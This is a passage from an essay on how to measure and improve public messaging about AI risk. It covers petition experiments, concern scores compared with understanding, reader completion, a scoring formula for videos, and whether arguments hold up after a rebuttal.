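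Hackenburg and colleagues' results do not show that ρ is zero, because 15 conditions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The true correlation in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is even wider in the second. Hewitt and colleagues' study of political ads cites contrary evidence from a 2021 review by O'Keefe, which found that the messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to be best at changing behavior. The petitions are also a fairly easy test of action, since signing takes little effort and the researchers paid people to have the conversations.

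Every strategy in the second experiment worked, and the best was only about a fifth better than the average, a pattern similar to that in the studies of essays. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to changing behavior may be getting people to engage at all, which would favor spending on reaching more people.

They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. About 8 in 10 Americans already want the government to prioritize human control of AI, so a campaign may achieve more by giving sympathetic people something to do than by worrying them more. Concern without action seems common. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, notes that three years of prominent warnings had not led to mass mobilization and that few people were searching online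 for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues blame the extinction message for this, but the lack of an obvious next step could also explain it.

### What a concern score leaves out

Even if all serious texts raised concern equally, some would be better than others, if only because they are more accurate. Choosing drafts by how much concern they raise can reduce accuracy. If exaggeration raises concern, the highest-scoring draft out of a hundred will probably exaggerate. A campaign can avoid this by checking the drafts for accuracy first and testing only those it would be willing to defend.

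A related objection to the study on stories about individual victims is that concern is a poor target without understanding. One of the researchers accepted that their outcome was imprecise. They had also warned that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

The objection is strong because the same score can reflect very different beliefs. A person who gives 7 out of 10 because they expect robots to become evil may stop worrying after learning that language models have no hatred of humans. Someone who gives the same 7 because they understand why a system could cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal would have no reason to change their answer on learning this. Understanding can also affect what people want done about the risk. A teacher, in particular, has reason to care whether students can explain the argument and its weaknesses,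 whatever score they give.

People also have to open a text and keep reading. If people who stop early are unaffected, raising the share who finish from 10% to 12% increases the total effect by 20%, more than the 16% gained by testing four texts on 2,400 people. A shorter introduction or a better subject line might achieve that for free.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch included this in a measure they proposed for comparing AI safety videos, which *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* discusses:

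$$\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

The three $Q$ terms rate the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment. Because the terms multiply, a video that almost nobody watches scores badly however good its argument is. But length also raises the score. If the same number of people watch half of a 40-minute video and half of a 20-minute video, the longer one scores twice as high, even if both make the same points. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that minutes watched are the wrong proxy if the goal is to get people to act.

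Finally, a text's effect has to last after the reader first hears a good objection. In the AI Impacts poll, short arguments mostly lowered people's estimates of the risk when counterarguments followed. Suppose that one essay raises concern by 0.6 points but loses 0.5 of them when a friend replies to it, while another raises concern by 0.4 and loses only 0.1. The first essay would do better in a test that measured concern right after reading, but the second would have three times the effect after the friend's reply. No study seems to have compared texts on AI risk this way, though it would be simple to show everyone the same rebuttal after they read and ask about their concern again.

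Writers can also include the best objections, with answers, in the text itself. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review gives no general reason to expect this to make an essay less persuasive.
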